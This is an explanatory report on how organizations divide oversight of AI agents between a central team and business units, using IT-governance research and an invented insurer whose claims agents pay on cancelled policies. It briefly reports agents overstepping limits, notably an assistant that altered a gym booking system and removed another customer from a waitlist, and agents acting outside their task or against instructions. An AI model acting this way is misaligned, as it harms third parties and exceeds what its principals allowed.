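# Centralized versus federated ownership of AI agent oversight inside organizations

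## What does it mean to own the oversight of an AI agent?

Centralized and federated ownership are two ways for an organization to decide who watches its AI agents, who may stop them and who is responsible when they cause damage. Under centralized ownership, one central team decides these things for the whole organization. Under federated ownership, the central team decides some of them and the business units decide the rest. A business unit is a division, department or subsidiary that runs its own work and uses agents in it. A third option is decentralized ownership, where each unit oversees its own agents. Companies debated the same choice for decades over who should make decisions about computers and software, and most of the usable evidence comes from that debate.

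### Agents and their permissions

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in an organization's systems with little or no step-by-step human direction. A chatbot that drafts a refund letter doesn't qualify. A program that reads the complaint, looks up the order and sends the money does. Official definitions run close to this one. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". (A newer web page from NIST's cybersecurity center, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has "SI agents", for "Super Intelligence", with nearly the same definition.)

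Somebody decides at deployment how much supervision an agent gets. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a Carnegie Mellon study of 695 documented incidents, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concluded that people's ability to notice, stop and undo a failure depends heavily on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. The same model can be set up to need approval before every step or to run all night unattended. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers at the oil company ExxonMobil rate what an agent can do, then decide separately what it may do. One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could technically run the whole job by itself, but the company requires a person to approve consequential repairs because a bad repair can corrupt downstream data.

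An agent acts through credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that a computer system accepts as proof of access rights. Ideally each agent has its own identity and narrow, short-lived rights. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two NIST identity specialists, describes what often happens instead: employees share their own logins with agents, developers give agents long-lived keys that open far more than the task needs, and agents on a laptop run under the user's account. Someone who later reads the log may be unable to tell whether the employee or the agent made a payment. A business unit can also run agents this way without the center knowing.

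Even clear permissions leave a gap, because an agent takes many actions in sequence and may pass part of the work to other agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that a series of individually authorized steps can produce an outcome that nobody approved. For example, an agent may be allowed to change a customer's bank details and to issue refunds, but a refund issued right after a change of details could send the money to a stranger.

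### What counts as misbehavior

A misbehaving agent is one whose actions break its instructions, its permissions or the organization's interests, whatever the cause. The cause is often mundane. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study from Texas A&M University, collected 199 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that did harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker, only an agent that ran into an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task. In 23 of the 72, the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database or the wrong recipient. In 21 it took a high-impact step for which a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit, in 10 it strayed outside its task, and in 7 it broke an explicit instruction. These counts are somewhat uncertain because AI models assigned the labels. When another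 model labeled the 72 again without seeing the first answers, it agreed on the cause in 55 of them. Public reports are also a skewed sample, since firms have little reason to announce failures that outsiders haven't noticed, such as overpaying customers.

When deciding who should oversee an agent, it helps to distinguish between plain errors, exceeded permissions and harmful ways of pursuing a task. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) gives a small example of the third. An AI assistant assigned to book gym classes altered the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant completed its task, and anyone who reads only the performance figures can mistake a harmful shortcut like this for good performance. An access log may reveal that an agent opened files outside its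 remit, but it won't reveal that an agent misread an insurance policy. Detecting that probably takes someone who knows the policy.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of 487 events, treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behavior combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority. Fixing a failure may therefore require changes to things the agent's owner doesn't control.

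### The tasks of oversight

Overseeing AI agents consists of seven tasks: listing the agents, granting them permissions, limiting their actions, watching them, stopping them, repairing any harm they cause and learning from their failures. The purpose of watching them is detection, which means that someone or something in the organization recognizes that an agent is misbehaving. Correction means stopping the agent, repairing the harm and removing the cause.

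The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written jointly with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, has recommendations for all seven. Organizations should keep a register of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any unregistered ones. They should give each agent the least access its task needs and require human approval before high-impact actions. People, rather than the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact. Organizations should also monitor the agent's tool calls and internal steps as well as its outputs, be able to interrupt it and reverse its actions, and trace incidents to causes in the wider system.

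Each of these involves a decision that someone must have the right to make. Listing agents can require deciding whether to cut off an unlisted one that a sales team depends on. Stopping an agent costs the unit that uses it money and leaves customers waiting. Repair may mean asking for money back from people who did nothing wrong, and learning may mean forcing another division to change an agent that has caused no trouble so far. The guide advises readers to "clearly assign responsibility and accountability for errors", but it doesn't specify whether to assign them to the center or the unit.

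The seven also don't all have to go to the same people. Fama and Jensen (1983) observed in *Separation of Ownership and Control* that organizations whose decision makers don't bear the main financial risk tend to have some people propose and carry out decisions and others approve and monitor them. The parallel with AI agents is loose but useful, because a claims department that gains from a fast agent has a reason to oversee it less strictly.

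### Who decides, who advises, who answers

The vocabulary for dividing such decisions comes from research on information technology (IT). In *Don't Just Lead, Govern*, a study of 256 enterprises, Weill (2004) defined governance as settling who makes each type of decision, who has input and how these people are held accountable. A decision right is the recognized authority to make a given type of decision. An input right is the right to be consulted without the power to decide. Accountability is the duty to answer for the result. An organization can assign it separately from both rights, so a manager may have to answer for an agent that she has no power to switch off.

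The named owner is the one person who answers for a particular agent. Stop authority is the right and the technical means to halt an agent without asking anyone else. For example, a head of claims doesn't have stop authority if they are allowed to order a halt but need an engineer in another department to revoke the agent's key.

Under centralized ownership, the central team holds the decision rights over agent oversight, though business units may have input rights. Under decentralized ownership, each unit holds the decision rights over its own agents. Federated ownership divides the decision rights by type, giving some to the central team and the rest to the units.

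"Federated" is easy to confuse with "federal", one of Weill's six patterns for making IT decisions, in which the center and the units make a single decision together. This report calls that a joint decision. The difference matters most in an emergency, when a joint decision to stop an agent must wait for both sides to agree. Weill thought the federal pattern was probably the hardest to use. Regulators use "federated" more loosely. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model bulletin for US insurers (NAIC, 2023) suggests "centralized, federated, or otherwise constituted committees" for governing AI, along with defined authority and chains of command, but does not define "federated".

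### An invented insurer

Tarn Mutual is a fictional insurance company with three divisions (home, motor and travel) and a central technology office. The home division uses an agent that settles claims under $2,000 without a person reviewing each one. The motor division runs a copy of that agent, and the travel division still settles claims by hand.

One night the technology office moves the company's policy records to a new database, which stores the cancellation date in a different field. The agent looks in the old field, finds it empty and treats every policy as active. Both copies start paying claims on policies that customers had cancelled. No attacker is involved, and every payment is below the limit.

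Who does what next depends on the arrangement. The federated column shows one possible division of the rights; others would fit the definition too.

| Task | Centralized | Decentralized | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Technology office keeps one register | Each division keeps its own list | Technology office keeps the register and can require divisions to enter their agents |
| Granting permissions | Technology office | Each division | Technology office for shared systems, divisions for their own files |
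| Setting limits | Technology office sets the $2,000 ceiling | Home and motor each set their own | Home and motor each set their own |
| Watching | Technology office monitors payments | Claims staff check samples | Claims staff check samples; technology office looks for patterns across divisions |
| Stopping | Technology office; divisions can only ask | Each division, for its own copy | Each division for its own copy; technology office for any agent |
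| Repairing | Technology office decides, with advice from claims staff | Each division recovers its own payments | Divisions recover payments; technology office corrects the data |
| Learning | Technology office changes the rules for all | Each division changes its own agent | Technology office investigates and can require changes everywhere |
| Named owner | A manager in the technology office | Each division's head of claims | Each division's head of claims |

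Suppose each copy of the agent pays 40 invalid claims a day at an average of $600, or $24,000 a day. Under centralized ownership, the technology office might notice the fault on the ninth day and take one more day to confirm it and halt both copies, for a loss of $480,000. Under decentralized ownership, a claims handler in the home division might recognize a customer who cancelled in the spring, and the head of claims might halt that division's copy after three days, for a loss of $72,000. But nobody tells the motor division, so its copy keeps paying invalid claims. The company loses less in total than under centralized ownership only if the motor division's own staff find the fault before day 17.

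Federated ownership does best in this example if the claims staff are still checking and the news reaches the right people. The home division notices the fault on the third day and alerts the technology office, which halts the motor copy within hours, so the loss is about $144,000. But the claims staff may have eased off because the technology office was watching too, while the technology office relied on them. This is accountability diffusion, the weakening of each party's sense of duty when several share it. The home division might also halt its own copy without the news reaching anyone who knows about the other one. This is a coordination failure, harm that arises because groups that each did their own part did not connect their information or actions. The figures are made up, and different ones would change the ranking. Which arrangement does best depends on how much sooner people close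 to the work notice a fault, and on whether the news then reaches those who can act on it elsewhere.

### What a good answer has to measure

Five outcomes would show which arrangement works best: the share of faults detected, the time to detection, the time to stop, the harm done and recurrence. All five need to be measured across the whole organization, because one division's records can give an incomplete picture. Under decentralized ownership, Tarn's home division performed very well by its own records.

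The share of faults detected is the hardest to measure, because nobody reports the faults they miss. A company would have to audit a random sample of settled claims, or plant false ones and count how many its overseers catch. Counts of reported faults can be very misleading, since a team that looks harder will report more.

Time to detection has to run from the first wrongful action. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), an audit of recent incidents, includes an event of 18 June that the developer did not detect until 11 August. Measuring from the first alarm would miss those 54 days. Time to stop runs from detection to the actual halt, including any wait for permission. The harm done should include losses from false alarms, such as valid claims that went unpaid while a sound agent was stopped.

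Whether an agent's mistake recurs shows whether anyone removed the cause. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M rebuilt 96 of their incidents offline and ran five current models on them. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard identified in the report as the cause. Restarting a stopped agent in the same surroundings therefore risks repeating the fault. At Tarn, the hazard is a mismatch between the agent and a database that the technology office runs, so the home division can halt its agent at once but still be unable to correct the records.

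No published study appears to compare the three arrangements on these measures for AI agents. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found that incident reports rarely document even an agent's approval requirements consistently, so it would be hard to compare the arrangements by sorting known incidents by who held which rights. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect. The largest part is the research on IT decisions, which mainly tracked business results such as profit and growth, in companies where a bad decision usually took months to cause damage.

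## Why would it matter whether the center or the business unit decides?

The economic theory of delegation starts from the fact that people in different positions in an organization have different knowledge and different goals. A decision can go wrong because the person making it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because that person gains from a choice that hurts the organization. Moving the decision to someone else often eases one problem and worsens the other. Economists developed the theory for investment, production and pricing, so it suggests which problems to look for in the oversight of AI agents but can't show how often each one occurs.

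### Knowledge that is hard to move

The case for local decisions goes back to a dispute over whether a government could plan an economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no planner could assemble the necessary facts, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads. He granted that a body of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but argued that they would still lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty.

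Hayek thought reporting to headquarters doesn't fix this because statistics combine things that differ in ways that matter for the decision. Tarn Mutual, the invented insurer whose agents paid claims on cancelled policies, is an example. If its home division pays 1,500 claims a day, 40 invalid ones at an ordinary $600 each barely change the daily total. The day looks normal to the technology office, even if a claims handler would recognize one of the customers.

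Hayek also saw a limit to local judgment, because the "man on the spot" needs some information about the wider system. In a market, prices supply it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without knowing the cause. A company has no such signal for a faulty agent, so someone has to tell others in the company about it.

Jensen and Meckling applied the idea to companies in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992). They called knowledge "specific" if it is hard to transfer and "general" if it is easy to transfer, and they counted a transfer as complete only when the recipient understands the message well enough to act on it. A company can bring knowledge and authority together either by sending the knowledge to the person who has the right to decide or by giving that right to the person who has the knowledge.

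The cost of sending knowledge is easy to underestimate. Afterwards, the crucial fact at Tarn fits in one sentence: the cancellation date is now in a different field. But nobody knew in advance that this detail would matter. To be safe, the technology office would have had to explain every change in the new database to every division, and Jensen and Meckling argue that the cost of that larger transfer is the one to count. They also point out that specific knowledge exists at every level. The technology office knows the database and the claims staff know the customers, so neither has everything needed to understand Tarn's fault. (Researchers have tested this matching of authority to knowledge on IT decisions, for example in a survey of 105 US companies that Zhang, in *Week8*, a course reading summary, describes.)

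AI may itself change which knowledge is hard to transfer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI will favor central control because it turns local know-how into data that headquarters can copy and lets headquarters process much more at once. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers who can't write contracts for every eventuality, so control over assets affects how much each invests in making the business work. In the model, λ is the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's investment, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could realize alone. Once local knowledge can move, central control is sure to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, that means coordination raises the value by more than 60%, though central control can also produce more with a smaller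 increase.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then assume that headquarters can handle only some of its units. With ten similar units, α still at 0.2 and capacity for five, λ must exceed about 2.5. If AI doubles the capacity to ten, the threshold halves to about 1.25. They accept that local decisions keep an advantage in rare cases, in turbulent periods and where communication is too slow. That concession matters a good deal for agent oversight, because many faults are rare cases that nobody has recorded before.

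In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to their paper, Goldfarb objects that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to transfer, and that AI could bring it to people elsewhere. For example, a restaurant owner could forecast demand with tools that once required a large company. Jensen and Meckling had already found examples of older technology centralizing decisions and decentralizing them. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used detailed data from its stores to direct them from headquarters, sometimes hour by hour, whereas J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to store managers, who then chose their own stock. So making information easier to share could give more control to either headquarters or local staff, depending on whether a company uses AI mainly to inform the central team about claims or to inform claims staff about the rest of the company.

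### Who is really in control

Jensen and Meckling argue that where a decision should be made depends on people's aims as well as their knowledge. The people closest to the work usually know the most about it, but their aims may conflict with the organization's. Tarn's claims staff, for example, may know the most about a faulty agent but also benefit from its speed. As a decision right moves down the hierarchy, losses from poor information fall until the right reaches the people who know the most, while losses from self-interest and the cost of controlling it rise. The best place for the right is the level where moving it one more step down would add as much to the second group of losses and costs as it would take away from the first. Even at that level, poor information and self-interest will still lead to some bad decisions.

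Keeping the right to decide at the center doesn't guarantee control either. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate, who may prefer different projects, choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates. Each decides how much effort to put into investigating, and learns either everything or nothing. If the superior has formal authority and knows the facts, she picks the project she prefers. If she knows nothing, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be much worse.

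A central team can officially own a decision that the business units actually make. If it must approve changes to 500 agents but has time to study only 50, it will approve most of the other 450 without studying them. Aghion and Tirole find the same effect for urgent decisions, which leave little time to check.

A well-informed superior also leads her subordinate to investigate less. His reward for investigating is proportional to the chance that she stays uninformed, so if she learns the facts half the time, each bit of effort brings him half as much as it would if she never learned them. Giving him the formal right to decide restores his initiative, but she loses control over his decisions.

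How much central checks on agents discourage staff in the business unit depends on the kind of fault. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ones in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement. In those models, more checking simply improves behavior. An agent that opens forbidden files has broken a known rule, so central checks for it needn't discourage anyone. But someone has to work out whether an agent has misread an insurance policy, and claims staff who expect to be overruled have less reason to try.

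Business units may also have less reason to speak up when the center decides. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's withholds information that would help her investigate, because she might use it to overrule him. A division that profits from a fast agent could likewise stay quiet about odd payments if reporting them might lead the center to switch the agent off. When the two sides have similar aims, this problem disappears, and central authority can even encourage communication.

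Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval, but the superior can review the result and stop the activity at some cost. Because of that cost, she stops it only when the loss is large. A federated company resembles this if each division runs its own agents and the center can halt any of them. This arrangement suits an agent that makes many small payments, where a review on the third day still prevents most of the damage. It offers little protection against an agent that can delete a customer database in one step.

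### When units can coordinate by themselves

Supporters of central control often argue that somebody has to make the units' decisions fit together. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, found that this is true less often than it seems. They modeled two equal divisions, each with one decision to make. A division loses money when its decision doesn't suit its own conditions and when the two decisions don't match. For the first division the loss is

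(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where d₁ and d₂ are the two decisions, θ₁ stands for local conditions that only the division's manager observes, and δ is the importance of matching relative to local fit. Managers can exaggerate when they describe their conditions, and nobody can verify what they say. The company can choose only who decides: a neutral headquarters, or each manager after the two have talked.

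Headquarters does better only when coordination matters enough (δ is high enough) and the managers are sufficiently biased toward their own divisions. Otherwise decentralization does better. If a manager puts less than 17/28 (about 61%) of the total weight on his own division's profit and the rest on the other's, decentralization does better however important coordination is.

Who decides affects how honestly managers describe their divisions' conditions. As coordination becomes more important, managers who expect headquarters to impose a compromise overstate their case more, while managers who make the decisions themselves and must match each other have more reason to be frank. By the formulas of Alonso and colleagues, if both managers care only about their own divisions, and matching decisions is as important as fitting them to local conditions, headquarters remains ignorant of 10% of the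 variation in a division's conditions and the other manager of 18%. When matching is ten times as important, the figures are 14% and 15%. Headquarters is always better informed than the other manager, but only slightly when matching is this important.

When applied to agent oversight, the result's weakest assumption is that managers know how their decisions affect each other. If Tarn's home and motor divisions share a daily budget for automatic payments, they can probably agree on limits without the technology office. But they can't negotiate over a dependence that neither has noticed, such as two agents reading the same outdated database field. The result therefore supports letting units settle known overlaps among themselves, but gives little reason to rely on them to find hidden ones.

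### How many faults would each side detect?

These models are about making good decisions, and none of them includes the number of faults detected. A calculation with invented numbers can connect them to detection. Suppose some faults, such as a misread policy, can be recognized only with local context, while others, such as two divisions paying for the same stolen laptop, show up clearly only when someone compares units. Suppose also that the units detect 80% of the local faults and 30% of the cross-unit faults, while the center detects 40% of the local faults and 80% of the cross-unit faults.

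Let s be the share of faults that are cross-unit. The units detect 0.8(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.8 − 0.5s of all faults, and the center detects 0.4(1 − s) + 0.8s = 0.4 + 0.4s. The two are equal when s = 4/9, or about 44%, where each detects about 58%. The center detects more faults than the units only when the cross-unit share is above that level.

Suppose the center and the business unit both watch, independently and at full effort, and an alarm from either is enough. A local fault then escapes only if both miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of cases. A cross-unit fault escapes in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. Together they detect 88% of local faults and 86% of cross-unit ones, more than either detects alone.

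That gain can disappear if each side relaxes because the other is watching. If relaxing multiplies all four detection rates by a factor k, the pair detects about 1.156k − 0.284k² of all faults at s = 4/9. When k is about 0.58, a cut of about 42% in each side's rates, the pair detects only 58% of faults, which is what one side would detect alone at its full rates.

| Who watches | Local faults detected | Cross-unit faults detected | All faults, if s = 4/9 |
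|---|---|---|---|
| Units alone | 80% | 30% | 58% |
| Center alone | 40% | 80% | 58% |
| Both, at full effort | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Both, with every rate cut by 42% | 59% | 56% | 58% |

A 42% cut in effort cancels the benefit of adding the center when s = 4/9, the value at which a single watcher is weakest and a second one helps most. If only one fault in ten is cross-unit, the units alone detect 75% of faults, and a cut of about 20% is enough. Measuring how much effort actually falls when groups share a duty requires experiments and field studies.

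### What happens when the assumptions change

The two watchers are unlikely to be fully independent, since a fault that is hard for one to see may be hard for the other too. Even in the worst case, where the weaker watcher for each kind of fault catches nothing that the stronger one misses, the pair still detects 80% of all faults. So at s = 4/9, about 22 of the 29 percentage points gained come from having a specialist for each kind of fault, and only about 7 come from the weaker watcher catching faults that the stronger one misses. In that worst case, though, a cut in effort of about 28% is enough to cancel the gain.

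The calculation also treats every fault as equally harmful. A fault that spans several business units may do more harm, which favors the center. If cross-unit faults do three times the damage of local ones, the center prevents more harm than the business units once cross-unit faults exceed 21% of all faults, instead of 44%.

Delay favors the units. Suppose they need 3 days to detect a fault, the center needs 10, and an undetected fault runs for 30. At s = 4/9, both still detect 58% of faults, but the average fault does damage for 14.4 days under the units and 18.4 under the center. Cross-unit faults would have to exceed 63% of the total for the average fault to do damage for fewer days under the center.

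False alarms raise the separate question of how many people should have to agree before an agent stops. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) considered two fallible reviewers of investment projects who tell each other only their verdicts. The organization accepts more projects, both good and bad, if either reviewer can approve one than if both must agree.

Halting an agent works the same way. Suppose two reviewers independently flag 80% of faulty agents and 5% of sound ones, and 10 of 1,000 agents are faulty. If one flag is enough, the company halts 9.6 of the faulty agents on average, along with about 97 sound ones. If both reviewers must agree, it halts 6.4 faulty agents and 2 or 3 sound ones. Acting on a single flag catches 3.2 more faulty agents but halts 94 more sound ones, so it is worthwhile only if missing a faulty agent does more than about 29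 times as much harm as halting a sound one. A short pause in claim payments may well do little enough harm to meet that condition, but shutting down an agent that routes emergency calls probably doesn't.

Requiring agreement is especially damaging when the reviewers are good at detecting different faults. In the earlier example, the units and the center together detected 87% of faults at s = 4/9. If both had to detect a fault before anyone acted, only 28% of faults would lead to a halt, half the share that either would stop alone. A joint decision also takes longer, so it suits restarting an agent better than stopping one.

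### One faulty rule in many places

The center's mistakes discussed so far have been separate misses, but a central team also writes rules, and a faulty rule can fail everywhere it applies. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* uses the analogy of two equally able investment managers. If each handles half of a fortune, the expected result is the same as if one handled all of it, but the result varies less, because a sole manager's bad judgment affects the whole fortune.

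Suppose a company has ten divisions, and any rule for limiting agents has a 10% chance of being faulty. If each division writes its own rule independently, one division on average has a faulty rule, and the chance that four or more do is 1.3%. If the center writes one rule for all, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten divisions have a faulty rule at once. If the company can absorb losses in three divisions but not in ten, a few faulty divisional rules may only cause a bad quarter, while a faulty central rule could make the company insolvent.

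Central staffing can add to the variation. In another model by Sah and Stiglitz, the top manager of a hierarchy chooses both a successor and a subordinate, while each manager in a decentralized organization chooses only their own successor. The hierarchy is more likely to end up with two competent managers, but also with two incompetent ones.

A better central team can offset the risk. If its rules were faulty less than 1.3% of the time, a failure in four or more divisions would be rarer under central rules than under separate ones. The center also has to repair a faulty rule only once. But the people who wrote the rule may be the wrong people to check it. If Tarn's technology office defines an active policy as one with an empty cancellation field and then checks payments against that definition, the check will pass every invalid payment.

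Divisions that own their oversight separately can still make the same mistakes. At Tarn, both copies of the agent would fail on the same night whoever owned them. Divisions also share weaknesses when they buy the same AI model or borrow each other's instructions. A central team can limit the damage from a common rule by introducing it in one division first and asking that division's staff to check the results before the others adopt it.

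## Which ways of dividing IT decisions go with better performance?

Control over corporate computing has moved back and forth between headquarters and business units for about sixty years. *Centralization and Decentralization Decisions* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2020) attributes the swings largely to technology. Mainframes needed central management, personal computers and the web let units choose and support their own systems, and virtualization and cloud computing later drew control back to the center. Research on the results is called "IT governance". *Framing the Frameworks* (Brown and Grant, 2005) found that the term was little used in the academic literature before the late 1990s. This research, unlike the economic models, has data from real organizations that divided their decisions differently.

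### Five decisions and six ways to make them

The most detailed account of who makes which IT decisions comes from Weill, then director of the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), which member companies fund. In 2002, the chief information officers (CIOs) of 256 enterprises in 23 countries answered a questionnaire about five decisions. These were principles (what role IT should play in the business), architecture (which technical standards everyone must follow), infrastructure (which shared services to build), applications (which software the business needs) and investment (where to spend money).

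Weill sorted the people who made each decision into six types with political names. The table gives the percentage of enterprises that used each type.

| Who decides | Principles | Architecture | Infrastructure | Applications | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior business executives ("business monarchy") | 27 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 30 |
| IT executives ("IT monarchy") | 18 | 73 | 59 | 8 | 9 |
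| Each unit's leaders ("feudal") | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Top executives together with the units ("federal") | 14 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 27 |
| IT executives with one business group ("duopoly") | 36 | 15 | 23 | 27 | 30 |
| Individual users ("anarchy") | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

IT executives alone decided architecture in 73% of the enterprises and infrastructure in 59%. No single arrangement was the norm for applications, which were the only decision that a sizeable share of enterprises (18%) left entirely to the units. An agent's credentials, its logs and the means of cutting off its access resemble infrastructure, while deciding what it should do with a claim is closer to an application need. Companies that keep their existing habits will probably treat the two differently.

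Weill's types separate IT people from business people as well as the center from the units. An IT monarchy can include IT staff from the units, so the 73% can include enterprises where headquarters didn't decide architecture alone. At the chemical company DuPont, a group with members from every region and strategic business unit proposed the architecture rules. The corporate CIO and the CIOs of the largest units then checked that the rules made sense for the business, and enforced them.

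For decisions about principles, applications and investment, more than 80% of the enterprises gave input rights to both top executives and the units, but at most 30% had the two decide together.

### How Weill measured good governance

Weill's main measure of success is a score based on each CIO's opinion of the CIO's own company. The CIOs rated the importance of four results from 1 to 5: cost-effective use of IT, good use of assets, growth and flexibility. They then rated, also from 1 to 5, how successfully governance had influenced each result. The score is

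100 × Σ(importance × influence) / Σ(5 × importance)

where the sums run over the four results. For example, a CIO might give the four results importance ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 2 and influence ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 2. The top sum is 52 and the bottom one is 75, so the score is about 69, which is also the average for the 256 enterprises. The top third scored above 74.

The formula amounts to 20 times the weighted average influence rating. An average company's governance therefore got about 3.45 out of 5, and a company needed about 3.7 to reach the top third. A CIO who gave more generous ratings could make up that quarter-point difference without governing any better.

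The score has some outside support, because it correlated with return on equity and growth in market value, which didn't depend on the CIOs' opinions. Among firms that pursued the same strategy, those with above-average governance were also more than 20% more profitable than those with poor governance. But a profitable year may make a CIO think well of the company's governance, and many other things affect profit. In the 2004 article, Weill doesn't claim a causal link between governance patterns and financial results. He and a colleague went further in the abstract of an earlier working paper behind the article, calling an effective governance structure "the single most important predictor of getting value from IT".

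### Where joint decisions did badly

Enterprises with high scores typically used duopolies for principles and investment. Those with low scores typically used Weill's "federal" type, in which the center and the units decide together. Federal decisions predicted a lower score in every area except applications.

Weill blamed delay and compromise. Decisions take longer when they involve more people and more stages, and a compromise that keeps everybody happy may not meet the needs of either the units or the whole enterprise. A few enterprises overcame these problems by making the success of the whole enterprise an important goal for all managers. Weill thought joint decisions about applications could work well if managers' rewards depended on the performance of both their unit and the whole enterprise, and if managers could tell the needs that units shared from those unique to one unit.

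Two other explanations fit the findings. Companies whose units quarrel may set up joint committees because no unit trusts another to decide, in which case bad relations cause both the committee and the low score. The CIOs may also have preferred arrangements that gave their own side a vote. A duopoly always includes IT executives, but a "federal" decision may not.

The success of duopolies also complicates the lesson, because a duopoly is still a shared decision, only with fewer parties. Suppose the technology office and the home division at Tarn Mutual must both agree before anyone stops an agent, and each independently answers within an hour 80% of the time. Both will answer within the hour 64% of the time. If the motor division and the chief executive must also agree, and they respond at the same rate, the figure falls to 41%.

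### The other meaning of "federal"

None of this shows that dividing decisions between the center and the units does harm. Other researchers used "federal" for that kind of division. Sambamurthy and Zmud (1999), in *Arrangements for information technology governance*, studied eight firms and three areas of authority: IT infrastructure, IT use (which includes budgets and daily operations) and the management of IT projects. In a later tabulation by Denford and colleagues, one firm was centralized, three were decentralized and four were federal. In all four federal firms, corporate IT controlled infrastructure, while divisions or line managers controlled use. Authority over projects lay with corporate IT in one of these firms, with the divisions in another and with line managers in the other two.

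| | "Federal" in Weill | "Federal" in Sambamurthy and Zmud |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The center and the units make one decision together | The center makes some decisions, the units make others |
| IT example | Top executives and unit leaders agree on an IT budget | Corporate IT sets technical standards, and divisions set priorities for using the systems |
| Agent example | The technology office and the home division must agree before an agent stops | The technology office controls the agent's credentials, and the home division sets its payment limit |
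| Likely weakness | Delay and compromise | Poor coordination between the parts |

Today's "federated" oversight is much closer to the second meaning. Weill's result is therefore a warning about one possible feature of a federated arrangement, a rule that both levels must agree before anyone acts. It doesn't count against arrangements that let each level act alone on its assigned decisions.

One of Weill's own findings gives some support to dividing decisions by type. There are 7,776 ways to assign five decisions among six governance types, and the ten most common accounted for a quarter of the enterprises. Of the three that Weill singled out for the best governance scores among these ten, one gave architecture and infrastructure to IT executives, used duopolies for principles and investment, and made applications a joint decision. The ranking is shaky because the ten combinations covered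 only about 64 enterprises, an average of six or seven each. None of the three left any decision to the units alone, while low-scoring enterprises typically left applications to them. This is mild evidence against letting each division decide alone what its agents may do.

Sambamurthy and Zmud mainly wanted to explain why firms choose one arrangement over another. They argued that several pressures act on a firm at once, and that these can reinforce each other, conflict, or include one strong enough to override the rest. A firm with competing objectives tends to become federal. Tarn would have competing objectives if it wanted a single claims system to save money while its divisions sold very different policies. Because all eight firms were good at IT, the cases show that each arrangement can work, but not how often each one fails.

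Some federal arrangements fail. Peterson, O'Callaghan and Ribbers (2000), in *Information technology governance by design*, studied six Dutch insurers and banks in 1998 and 1999, using 40 interviews and internal documents. All six were federal in the second sense, with infrastructure under corporate IT and applications elsewhere. Two had high IT performance, two moderate and two low. The two best had business managers who understood IT, frequent informal contact across units and a shared understanding of the company's plans. One of them rotated its IT managers between divisions. In the two worst, Peterson and colleagues found political conflict and growing distrust between business and IT managers.

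All six companies had committees or other formal structures for coordination, so those alone didn't distinguish the better performers from the worse ones. Peterson and colleagues concluded that the federal form is "a high-risk structure" that depends largely on relationships between people. But six companies are too few to isolate the cause. The two worst also pursued cost savings more than innovation and gave authority over applications to divisional IT staff, whereas the two best gave it to business managers. *Information Technology Governance Processes Under Environmental Dynamism* (Peterson, Parker and Ribbers, 2002), a later study of nine organizations with 88 interviews, again found that effective governance combined formal methods with social abilities, such as actively resolving conflicts.

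At Tarn, dividing decision rights correctly on paper would achieve little unless someone in claims knew whom to call in the technology office and expected that person to listen.

### A comparison of 45 state governments

US states are useful to compare because they have similar basic structures but divide authority over IT very differently. Denford and colleagues used a 2005 survey in which 45 states reported on twelve responsibilities, such as budgeting, technical standards and project management. For each one, the CIO could recommend what agencies should do, approve what they did, manage the work for them, or have no role. Maine's CIO had only the approval role in eleven of the twelve areas, while Minnesota's had all three roles in eleven.

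Denford and colleagues first checked which responsibilities tended to go together. Eight responsibilities formed three groups that matched Sambamurthy and Zmud's areas of infrastructure, use and projects. In each area, they counted a state as centralized if it was above the median after adjusting for population. They counted a state as high-performing if it appeared in a 2006 ranking of the top 25 states for effective use of technology.

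States with central control of at least two of the three areas usually did well. The proportions Denford and colleagues report imply the following counts, with four states in other combinations.

| Areas the center controlled | States | High-performing states |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 13 | 11 |
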